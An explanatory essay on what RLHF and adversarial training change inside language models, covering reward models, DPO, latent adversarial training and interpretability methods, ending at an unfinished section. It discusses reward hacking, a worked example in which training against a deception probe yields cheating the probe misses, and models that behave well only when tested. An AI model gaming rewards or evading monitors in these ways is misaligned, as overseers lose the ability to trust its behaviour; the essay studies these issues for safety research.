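# What RLHF and adversarial training change inside a language model, and how to find out

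## How RLHF and adversarial training work, and what can be measured inside a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people prefer. Adversarial training is meant to make a model more reliable. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, then train it to behave well on them. In both methods, developers decide which outputs count as good, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its outputs) to make those outputs more likely.

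Neither RLHF nor adversarial training specifies what should change inside the model. Suppose a model used to explain how to break into a house but declines after training. The training may have erased the instructions from the weights. It may instead have left them there and added something that blocks them, either in general or only for the phrasings used in training. The model can respond the same way in all three cases on the prompts developers test, so researchers have to measure its internal state to tell them apart.

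### One prompt through the pipeline

Someone who asks a model "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" may be a burglar, or may have promised to feed the neighbour's cat.

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any continuation of a prompt. Given the question about the door, a base model might answer it or might add a second question, since questions on web pages often come in lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued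 with executive orders, gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant of this kind.

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to predict those answers token by token, exactly as in pretraining but on much narrower data. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT inherited, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. Say that after fine-tuning our model splits evenly on the door question. Half the time it explains how to get past the lock, and half the time it declines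 and suggests ringing the neighbour. (A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of wordings. Two answers keep the arithmetic short.)

Next the developer collects comparisons. Labellers see several answers to one prompt and rank them; Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, as Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe, by adding a linear layer on top that outputs the score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

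`P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x,A) − r(x,B) )`, where `σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))`

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring answer. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer the refusal to the lock instructions, the refusal can score 1 and the instructions 0.

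Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model generates answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each whole answer, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. There is an obvious danger. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and hard optimisation against it tends to turn up answers that score well and that people would dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started:

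`maximise  E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )`

In this objective, p is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and y is an answer sampled from p. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the answers that p produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. A larger coefficient β penalizes this divergence more heavily, which keeps p closer to p_ref but limits how much it can change to increase the reward.

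The training recipe has grown since 2022. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts where correct answers can be rewarded directly, without a model of human preferences. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds. RLHF is now one of several stages, so a comparison between a base model and a released assistant shows the combined effect of all of them.

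### What the KL-penalised objective settles and what it leaves open

The objective has an exact solution, and it is a simple one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in this form:

`p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )`

The ideal model's probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For the door question, both answers start at 0.5 and the reward gap is 1. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of refusing become e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4 to one, which gives a probability of 0.88 for the refusal and 0.12 for the instructions.

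The best attainable model still gives the worse answer one time in eight because the penalty grows as a model moves away from its starting point. A model that always refused would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.65. A model that stayed at its starting point would get a reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The model that refuses 88% of the time gets a reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.72, the highest of the three.

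Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting model. If the fine-tuned model had refused only 1 per cent of the time, the same reward and the same β would have raised that to about 7 per cent. The formula also never reduces an answer's probability to zero, because any finite reward leaves a positive multiplier. At β = 0.05 the lock instructions would keep a probability of about two in a billion, too low to detect with any practical amount of sampling. To ban an answer completely, a developer would have to define a different target that multiplies the probability of forbidden answers by zero. Korbak and colleagues discuss such targets as an alternative.

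The formula specifies how often the ideal model gives each answer, but not how the network produces it. Adding a filter to the fine-tuned model's outputs could reach the exact optimum without changing any weights. The filter would pass every refusal, pass a set of lock instructions with probability e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, and draw a new answer whenever it discarded one. Users would then see refusals 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning approaches the same target by changing the weights, and many different changes would work. Korbak and colleagues make the general point when they separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it.

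The approximation is also a source of uncertainty. The formula holds for every prompt x, but training samples only some prompts and stops after a finite number of steps. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on which internal change the optimiser found.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum so that the reward stands alone on one side. The reward then equals β·log(p/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

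`L = −log σ( β·log[ p(y_w|x)/p_ref(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ p(y_l|x)/p_ref(y_l|x) ] )`

The labeller preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l. When training starts, p equals p_ref, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs the model has in the wrong order. The two methods agree on our example. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer the refusal, the average loss is lowest when the bracket equals 1. With β = 0.5, that happens when the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.88 and the other answer 0.12.

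The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. When more than two answers are possible, training can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls more. The lost probability goes to some third answer that no labeller compared. Like the RLHF objective, the loss has no term for anything inside the network.

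### Adversarial training

Preference training covers the prompts that a developer thought to collect. A user can ask about the door in other ways: as a scene in a heist film, in Welsh, or with a string of odd characters at the end that happens to tip the model into answering. Adversarial training goes looking for such inputs. Its standard formulation, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) popularised, nests one optimisation inside another:

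`min over θ of  E[ max over x′ in A(x) of  L(θ; x′, y) ]`

The weights are θ, the desired answer is y (here, a refusal), and L is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. A(x) is the attack model, which specifies the disguises the attacker may use. The inner step finds the disguise that produces the highest loss. The outer step changes the weights to reduce the loss on that disguise, and the two steps repeat. Any assurance the procedure gives applies only to the attacks in A(x), and only to the extent that the inner search finds the worst of them.

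Adversarial inputs are harder to search for in text than in images. A gradient can show which tiny change to make to an image, but text has no intermediate values between one word and another. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that attackers cannot apply gradient methods directly because tokenisation is not differentiable. People or programs therefore have to try out actual strings.

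Latent adversarial training (LAT) gets round this by disturbing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes while processing a prompt. Following *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), split the model into an early part f, which turns text into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into output probabilities. The objective becomes:

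`min over θ of  max over δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of  L( g(f(x) + δ), y )`

The disturbance δ is a vector of length at most ε. In the targeted version, the attacker picks δ to make one particular bad answer likely, such as the lock instructions. In the untargeted version, the attacker only pushes the model away from the good answer. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes this version as suited to failures that nobody has foreseen. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings for a targeted run: disturbances of length below 6 at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24, with 16 gradient steps to find each disturbance and 500 fine-tuning steps overall.

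A(x) was a set of texts that a person could read. When the attack moves inside the model, the set of permitted δ is instead a ball around a point in activation space, which includes states that no prompt would produce. Training against these states may protect the model from phrasings that nobody has thought of, but it may also spend effort on states that never arise. Nobody can translate a given ε into a list of prompts that the model now withstands.

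### Why these methods count as black-box

"Black box" has two meanings here. In computer security, it refers to access. A black-box attacker can send queries and read replies but cannot see inside the system. RLHF is not black-box in this sense, because the developer has every weight and the training algorithm sends a gradient through all of them. The other meaning refers to understanding. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that work even though their internal mechanisms are poorly understood. Ouyang and colleagues used it the same way when they called their model "a big black box" whose beliefs they could not infer.

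The second meaning is the useful one for training methods. A black-box alignment method trains or tests a model through its inputs and outputs, without using any understanding of its internals. In RLHF, for example, the gradient shows which small change to each weight would raise the output's score, but no step involves working out what the weight does. A white-box method reads or alters activations or weights based on what they represent.

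Latent adversarial training counts here as a black-box method, even though it perturbs the model's activations. The search chooses the perturbation δ by its effect on the output, and nobody needs to know what δ represents.

### Tools for looking inside, on the same prompt

Most current language models are transformers, which process a prompt through a stack of layers. At each token position the model maintains a vector called the residual stream, which is several thousand numbers long in a large model. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, and attention lets a layer also use the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. So whatever leads the model to begin its answer with "Sure, start by" rather than "I can't help" must be present in the residual stream at the end of our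 prompt, before the first word of the answer appears.

Researchers usually try to describe these vectors in terms of features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to something a person can put into words. One direction might stand for locks, another for somebody else's property, and a third for declining. On this view, a vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call this the linear representation hypothesis and treat it as a working assumption that holds for some concepts but not all. A related idea, superposition, is that a network can hold many more features than its vectors have dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once. This would explain why single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

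A **probe** tests whether a model's activations carry a particular piece of information. To build one for refusal, a researcher records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of, say, 500 requests that the model declines and 500 that it answers, then fits a simple classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier works on new requests, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it. A probe picks up anything that correlates with refusal in the sample, so if most of the declined requests mention crime, it may be detecting crime vocabulary.

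**Activation patching** tests what the model actually uses. The researcher runs the model on our prompt, which it mostly refuses, and on a similar one, "How do I open my own front door without a key?", which it mostly answers. During the second run, the researcher overwrites the residual stream at one layer and position with the vector from the first run. Suppose the model refuses the first prompt with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.05, and the patch raises the second probability to 0.70. The patched vector carried over about 78 per cent of the difference. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the decision forms. Researchers can also patch between two models, for instance from an assistant into its base model, if the vectors have the same length and directions still mean roughly the same thing after post-training.

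Patching moves a whole vector, with everything in it, and so locates a behaviour without describing it. **Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) attempt the description. An SAE is a small two-layer network that a researcher trains on a very large number of recorded activations. Its encoder turns a vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from a learned dictionary of directions:

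`s = ReLU(W·h + b)`, `h′ = D·s + c`, minimising `‖h − h′‖² + λ·Σs`

Here h is the original vector, s the list of strengths and D the dictionary. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and λ sets how strongly training favours short lists. For the door prompt the output might be 2.1 of one dictionary entry, 1.4 of another and 0.9 of a third. The entries arrive without names. Someone has to read the passages on which each is active and propose a label, and the label may be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues list further weaknesses: the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, the dictionary depends on the text that the researcher trained it on, and an SAE describes activations while leaving open how the weights compute them. (A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once, so that their features share one dictionary.)

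**Steering** and **ablation** check whether a proposed feature does what its label claims. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever part of the vector lies along that direction:

`steering: h + α·v`, `ablation: h − (h·v)·v`, with v of length 1

A two-dimensional example shows how steering and ablation differ. Suppose h = (3, 1) and the supposed refusal direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), so the strength of the feature is h·v = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 changes h to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the strength to 4.6, while ablation changes h to (1.44, −1.08) and reduces the strength to zero. If v controls refusal, steering should make the model decline even the question about one's own door, and ablation should make it stop declining the question about the neighbour's.

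If the model, after ablation, gives accurate instructions for opening the lock, then post-training left that knowledge recoverable in the weights. A vague or garbled answer is harder to interpret because training may have erased the knowledge, the ablation may have damaged the model's ability to write about anything, or the base model may never have known how to open the lock.

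## Why methods that train on behaviour are expected to dominate

Developers could use probes, steering and ablation to train models as well as to study them. For example, they could include a probe's reading in the reward or ablate a direction during training. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team would like to see more of this, but in late 2025 it named two obstacles. Methods that use internals would probably need "significant success" before anyone put them into production, because they require large changes to standard training systems. They would also have to beat the "extremely strong baseline" of getting better data.

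RLHF requires no understanding of a model's internals, so a developer can run the same loop on next year's model. Switching to training that uses a refusal feature would add work. The developer would first have to find the feature, choose a layer at which to read it, and keep checking that it still represents refusal after thousands of weight updates. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire argues for this kind of training, but lists the drift in what model components mean among the problems it has yet to solve.

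Training on better data is hard to beat because it targets the failure directly. Suppose a model explains how to pick a lock whenever the request is written as a film scene. The developer can collect a thousand such scenes, pair them with good answers and train the model on them. If the failure disappears, searching inside the model for the direction that controls refusal would only have added expense.

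Training on behaviour also doesn't require a theory of the model, because the developer only has to recognise a good answer. The DeepMind team grants that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. An incomplete account of a model can still help someone choose the next experiment, but it is riskier as a training target because an optimiser tends to exploit whatever the account leaves out.

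### Training against a probe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, summarised this last worry as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A developer who penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception encourages it both to deceive less and to deceive in ways the probe cannot detect. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post that quotes Yudkowsky and agrees with him, argues that the relative strength of these two effects depends on how the penalty reaches the weights.

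One option is to add the probe's output to the loss and backpropagate through the probe. The probe measures a single direction, while the behaviour may involve circuits throughout the network. The easiest way to lower the probe's output is therefore to rotate the representation slightly, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. The other option is to use the probe only to score finished answers. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that score badly less likely, without any gradient passing through the probe. In the post's example, the model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

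That holds for the first steps of training. Whether it continues to hold depends on how much reward the undetected cheats earn. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at programming tasks cheat the tests, and that a probe catches 49 of every 50 cheats and never flags an honest attempt. An honest attempt earns a reward of 0.5 and a cheat earns 1, but the developer subtracts 1 from anything the probe flags. The formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), then gives these invented attempts the following shares:

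| | At the start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| Cheats the probe catches | 49% | 25% | under 1% |
| Cheats the probe misses | 1% | 4% | 75% |

With gentle optimisation, cheating falls from 50 to 29 per cent. With hard optimisation it rises to 75 per cent, and the probe detects almost none of it. The difference arises because cheating earns extra reward. If the rewards were equal, honest attempts would outnumber undetected cheats by fifty to one at any value of β. A probe is therefore much safer to use in training when the task itself does not reward the behaviour that the developer wants to remove.

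Goodfire reports some success with a variant in which a probe for hallucinations (claims that a model makes up) supplies the reward and runs on a frozen copy of the model. Training could change the text that the probe judged, but not how the frozen copy represented any given text. According to Goodfire, the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result and announced it before publishing the details. Using a frozen copy also doesn't fix the cases in the bottom row of the table, because the probe misjudged those attempts from the start.

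### Changing what a model learns from the same data

A developer can also leave the reward alone and use the model's internals to influence which solution it learns. This can help because models usually learn more from a dataset than its makers intended. For instance, training a model on one narrow bad habit sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. The Google DeepMind team proposes testing such methods on whether they can change what a model learns during fine-tuning without altering the data or the loss.

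Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. Preventative steering does the reverse and adds the unwanted concept during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. In the notation used earlier for latent adversarial training, with h for the activations, g for the rest of the network and v for the direction of the unwanted concept, the two training losses are:

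`CAFT: L( g(h − (h·v)·v), y )`, `preventative steering: L( g(h + α·v), y )`

Under CAFT the model cannot reduce its loss by using v, so the optimiser has to fit the data some other way. Preventative steering adds a vector during training. If the training answers show a bad trait and the vector already produces it, the gradient should do little to build that trait into the weights. The trait should then disappear when the developer removes the vector.

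Neither method is guaranteed to work. The DeepMind team warns that enough pressure from gradient descent breaks all such interventions. They are most hopeful about cases where the data allow two solutions and the method only has to tip the model towards one, because after a modest push, learning that solution becomes easier than working around the intervention.

Goodfire wants to make the choice for every training example. Its illustration is a model that learns from mathematics written in pirate-speak, and so improves at mathematics and starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the update down with a sparse autoencoder, scoring each feature i by:

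`a_i = average over tokens of  s_i · ( d_i · ∂L/∂h )`

Here s_i is the feature's strength at a token, d_i is its direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the last term is the gradient of the loss at the residual stream. Suppose a pirate feature has strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8) at some token, and the gradient there is (−1, −0.5). The feature's score is 2 × (−0.6 − 0.4) = −2. The negative score means that strengthening the pirate feature would lower the loss, so training on this example will tend to strengthen it. The developer could then keep the mathematical part of the update and discard the rest.

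Goodfire acknowledges that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to express the same thing. The company says it has algorithms that avoid this, but describes its current techniques as suited to relatively simple behaviours and small circuits. Better data remains the easier solution until someone shows that these techniques work better than training on mathematics answers without pirate speech.

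### What the automated researchers chose

In an Anthropic project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten alignment failures to repair and let them choose their methods. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is a broader claim. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already built an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy through fine-tuning.

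Five agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could use any intervention, including steering, but each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The target models were small, at roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator computed how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

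`closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)`

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve any one of them scores zero. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

The agents mostly trained on behaviour. Of their 1,601 proposed methods, 56 per cent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28 per cent on preference optimisation such as DPO. But 24 per cent added activation steering, and against jailbreaks the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to the model's refusal direction. The winning method against sycophancy also used the model's internals, steering a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction and training the original to match that copy. The project therefore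 only partly supports the argument that methods that train on behaviour will dominate.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy search with some tools forbidden, on a model with 2 billion parameters:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public datasets, unaltered | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
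| The same, plus a KL term that pulls the model towards a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Freedom over the data achieved very little here. The largest gain came from a better loss, which the DeepMind team counted as part of the baseline that methods using internals must beat, so this result still favours methods that ignore internals. Steering was the main addition in the last row, although that run also allowed preference optimisation and other tools. Each figure comes from a single run on one failure and one model, and Chen and colleagues did not check these four runs on unseen benchmarks.

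Changing the training data worked much better in a trial on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. The checkpoint had already gone through some supervised training on alignment data, and the audit covered the same ten failures the search was trying to reduce. Still, a small search over data came close to a full production process on the failures it targeted.

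How often the agents chose a method is weaker evidence than how well it worked, because they began from a survey of published work and tended to settle on whichever approach was most common in it. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods were variations on one approach. Anthropic also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their durability is unknown.

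The larger limitation is that every failure Chen and colleagues studied had a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to supervise, where people and agents can overlook the same systematic errors. A developer could then be wrongly confident that a model is aligned. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem, so their success is evidence about failures that somebody can already measure.

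### Failures that testing may not find

Deception is an obvious example of a failure that is hard to measure from outside. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei compares behavioural tests for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might tell you something but isn't reliable. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, and says Anthropic is aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

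This challenges the dominance argument less than it appears to. In Amodei's analogy, a doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. The treatment could be RLHF and adversarial training alone, with interpretability tools as the scan. A conflict arises only if developers also train against the scan, because it may then stop being an independent check. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, which would help as long as changes that made the first set miss a problem did not also make the second miss it.

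ARC, the Alignment Research Center, rejects more of the black-box approach. If a model does something catastrophic on one prompt in a million, a test of 100,000 random prompts has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from the weights, without having to observe a failure first. Its planned pipeline would track structure as it forms in the network during training, use it to improve an estimate of how often the model will fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

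ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. For example, consider estimating the average value of the whole numbers up to 2^30, where a number's value is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have values adding up to +40, ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the values should balance out and that one value carries no information about another. It therefore uses zero as the estimated total for the remaining numbers and divides 40 by 2^30, which gives about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero. If the argument about balance were wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong too, and correcting it would require finding the structure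 that the argument missed.

So far ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training fills them with structure. ARC says it does not yet fully understand how to find such structure and use it in an estimate, even for a single non-trivial example.

ARC's executive director estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods, including training on behaviour, monitoring and most current interpretability, will break down before broadly superhuman AI. This estimate is a judgement and isn't based on a calculation. The director gives ARC's own most ambitious goals about a 10 per cent chance of success in time. Even if these estimates are right, one can still expect most developers to keep training on behaviour, which is a reason to find out what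 that training does.

### What an explanation would be for

The proposal to use interpretability in this way is several years old. *Marius' alignment agenda*, an undated document by Marius Hobbhahn that discusses results from 2022, describes RLHF and adversarial training as "two black-box approaches to alignment". Hobbhahn argued that researchers should understand both much better because developers would probably use them. This part of the agenda belongs to a wider programme he called the science of deep learning, in which researchers choose a phenomenon, form a precise hypothesis about it, and try to break the hypothesis. He credited much of the programme to a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and said it increasingly resembled the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability. He later added that readers should not assume he still stood behind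 all of it.

Hobbhahn was struck by how little data the methods needed. By his reading, RLHF used 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it outperformed a 175-billion-parameter baseline. For adversarial training, he cited a project at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, in which filtering reduced unsafe story completions from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent. That figure is for a "baseline classifier", so it does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. He proposed comparing attention patterns before and after training, finding the parts of the network that change most, and measuring how the effect grows from 10 prompts to 10,000. His main test of understanding was whether researchers could make predictions, such as whether a network will learn a given property, before training it.

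In its 2025 agenda, the Google DeepMind team describes a practical use for the same idea. Researchers who develop a safety technique would compare models before and after applying it, or models trained with and without it, to see what the technique "actually accomplished". The team mentions a comparison of this kind for reasoning training, which showed that the base model could already backtrack and reconsider when prompted to, and that training mostly taught it when to do so. A similar finding about RLHF would help explain why so few examples suffice.

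An explanation of this kind could help a developer predict where a repair will fail. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model processes), the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three larger searches on jailbreaks also transferred poorly, with average changes on unseen benchmarks close to zero. Chen and colleagues describe the amount of transfer as "hard to foresee before running the experiment". If a developer had found that the internal change in the winning model responded to one benchmark's format, they could have foreseen the poor transfer.

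Developers also have to choose between methods that look equally good. Chen and colleagues audited four of the methods against deception, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the benchmark ranking scored 5.4 and the overall winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. A method from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model. Developers could therefore use the benchmarks to rule out the bad method, but not to choose between the good ones. They would have some basis for choosing if two methods changed different things inside the model and that difference predicted something about later behaviour.

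The third use is in designing training data. One of the human researchers whom Chen and colleagues recruited for comparison wanted to stop a small model from denying facts it knew when a user pressured it. The researcher cited a patching experiment by Irpan and colleagues (2025) on the same model, in which copying activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised the rate at which the model resisted pressure from 49 to 86 per cent. This suggested that the model still had the right answer and that the pressure kept the model from giving it. The researcher therefore proposed training the model to answer pressured questions with the answers it gives to neutral prompts, which is ordinary fine-tuning on data that an internal measurement helped to shape.

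It was the best human proposal for that failure. But the agents' best method used the same core idea, and in its write-up they diagnosed the failure by comparing the model's answers with and without pressure and didn't mention the patching result. They did use one finding about internals, that factual recall happens largely in the feed-forward layers, and trained only the attention layers to preserve the model's factual knowledge. Neither case shows how much the internal evidence contributed, because nobody ran the same search without it.

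A serious objection is that researchers may be able to learn everything they need about generalisation from behaviour, by training many models and testing them on many kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues remedied poor transfer by optimising several benchmarks at once, without examining the model's internals. An agent costs them about $4 an hour. The objection is right when a failure is common, a test exists and training takes half an hour, because running the experiment is then usually cheaper than explaining the model.

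The case for expecting methods that train on behaviour to dominate weakens as experiments get slower and failures get rarer. A developer can't train a frontier model hundreds of times to see which version generalises best, or optimise against a benchmark for a failure nobody has thought of. Two models can also agree on every prompt in a test and differ elsewhere, for instance because one behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. More prompts of the same kind won't distinguish them, but measuring their internals might, if it shows the developer which untried prompts to test next.

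## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

Language models often agree with users who are wrong. Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 40 per cent of the time, and a developer uses RLHF to reward corrections until the figure falls to 5 per cent. At least six different changes could explain the improvement. Training may have:

1. suppressed the tendency to agree and left the machinery behind it intact
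2. changed mainly how answers begin
3. made corrections, which the base model already produced sometimes, more frequent
4. selected a more candid character from those the model learned in pretraining
5. given the model a new aim, such as pleasing whoever rates its answers
6. tied candour to signs that the model is in training or under test

### Suppression

On this account, the parts of the network that produce a bad behaviour still work after training, but something stops them from affecting the output. Lee and colleagues argued for a version of this in 2024, after finding that DPO bypassed the parts of a model that produce toxic text without removing them. In the door example, the network would still retrieve the lock instructions, but a refusal feature would override them.

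Suppression would explain why safety training is so easy to undo. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples compromised a model's safety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites similar results, including some from ordinary instruction-following data. But in one of these experiments, the examples showed an assistant that accepts every instruction. Training on them may have switched the model to a more obedient character, in which case the result would support persona selection as much as suppression.

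The alternative to suppression is erasure. A researcher can compare the trained model with a similar one that never had the bad behaviour. If both take equally long to learn the behaviour, and no ablation or patch restores it in the trained model, suppression is probably wrong.

### A change in how answers begin

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small dataset should be enough for alignment. *LIMA* used 1,000 prompts with responses in a consistent style.

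Chen, Perin and colleagues tested how far a change of style could go. They took the base versions of LLaMA 2, froze every transformer layer, and trained only the output layer, which converts the final residual stream into token probabilities, to imitate the chat version. The modified model could choose different words, but it had to choose them using whatever the base model's layers had already computed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

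| Measure | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Informative and true answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Correct answers in school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the safety gain but only about half of the gain in mathematics. Chen, Perin and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most over roughly the first 10 tokens of an answer, and that the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. Other work also suggests that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

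These results show that a shallow change can match the chat model's safety scores, but the original training may have worked differently. A shallow change can also be large, since this output layer has about 131 million weights. Style alone didn't make the model safe. When the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on *LIMA*'s examples, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 66 to 84 per cent.

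One explanation is that training mainly changed how answers begin. It shifted the odds between openings such as "I can't" and "Sure", and the model then continues consistently with the opening it wrote. A researcher can test this by writing the first ten tokens of a bad answer and letting the model continue. If the model returns to good behaviour about as often as it behaves well when it writes its own opening, the explanation is wrong for that behaviour.

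### More of what the base model already did

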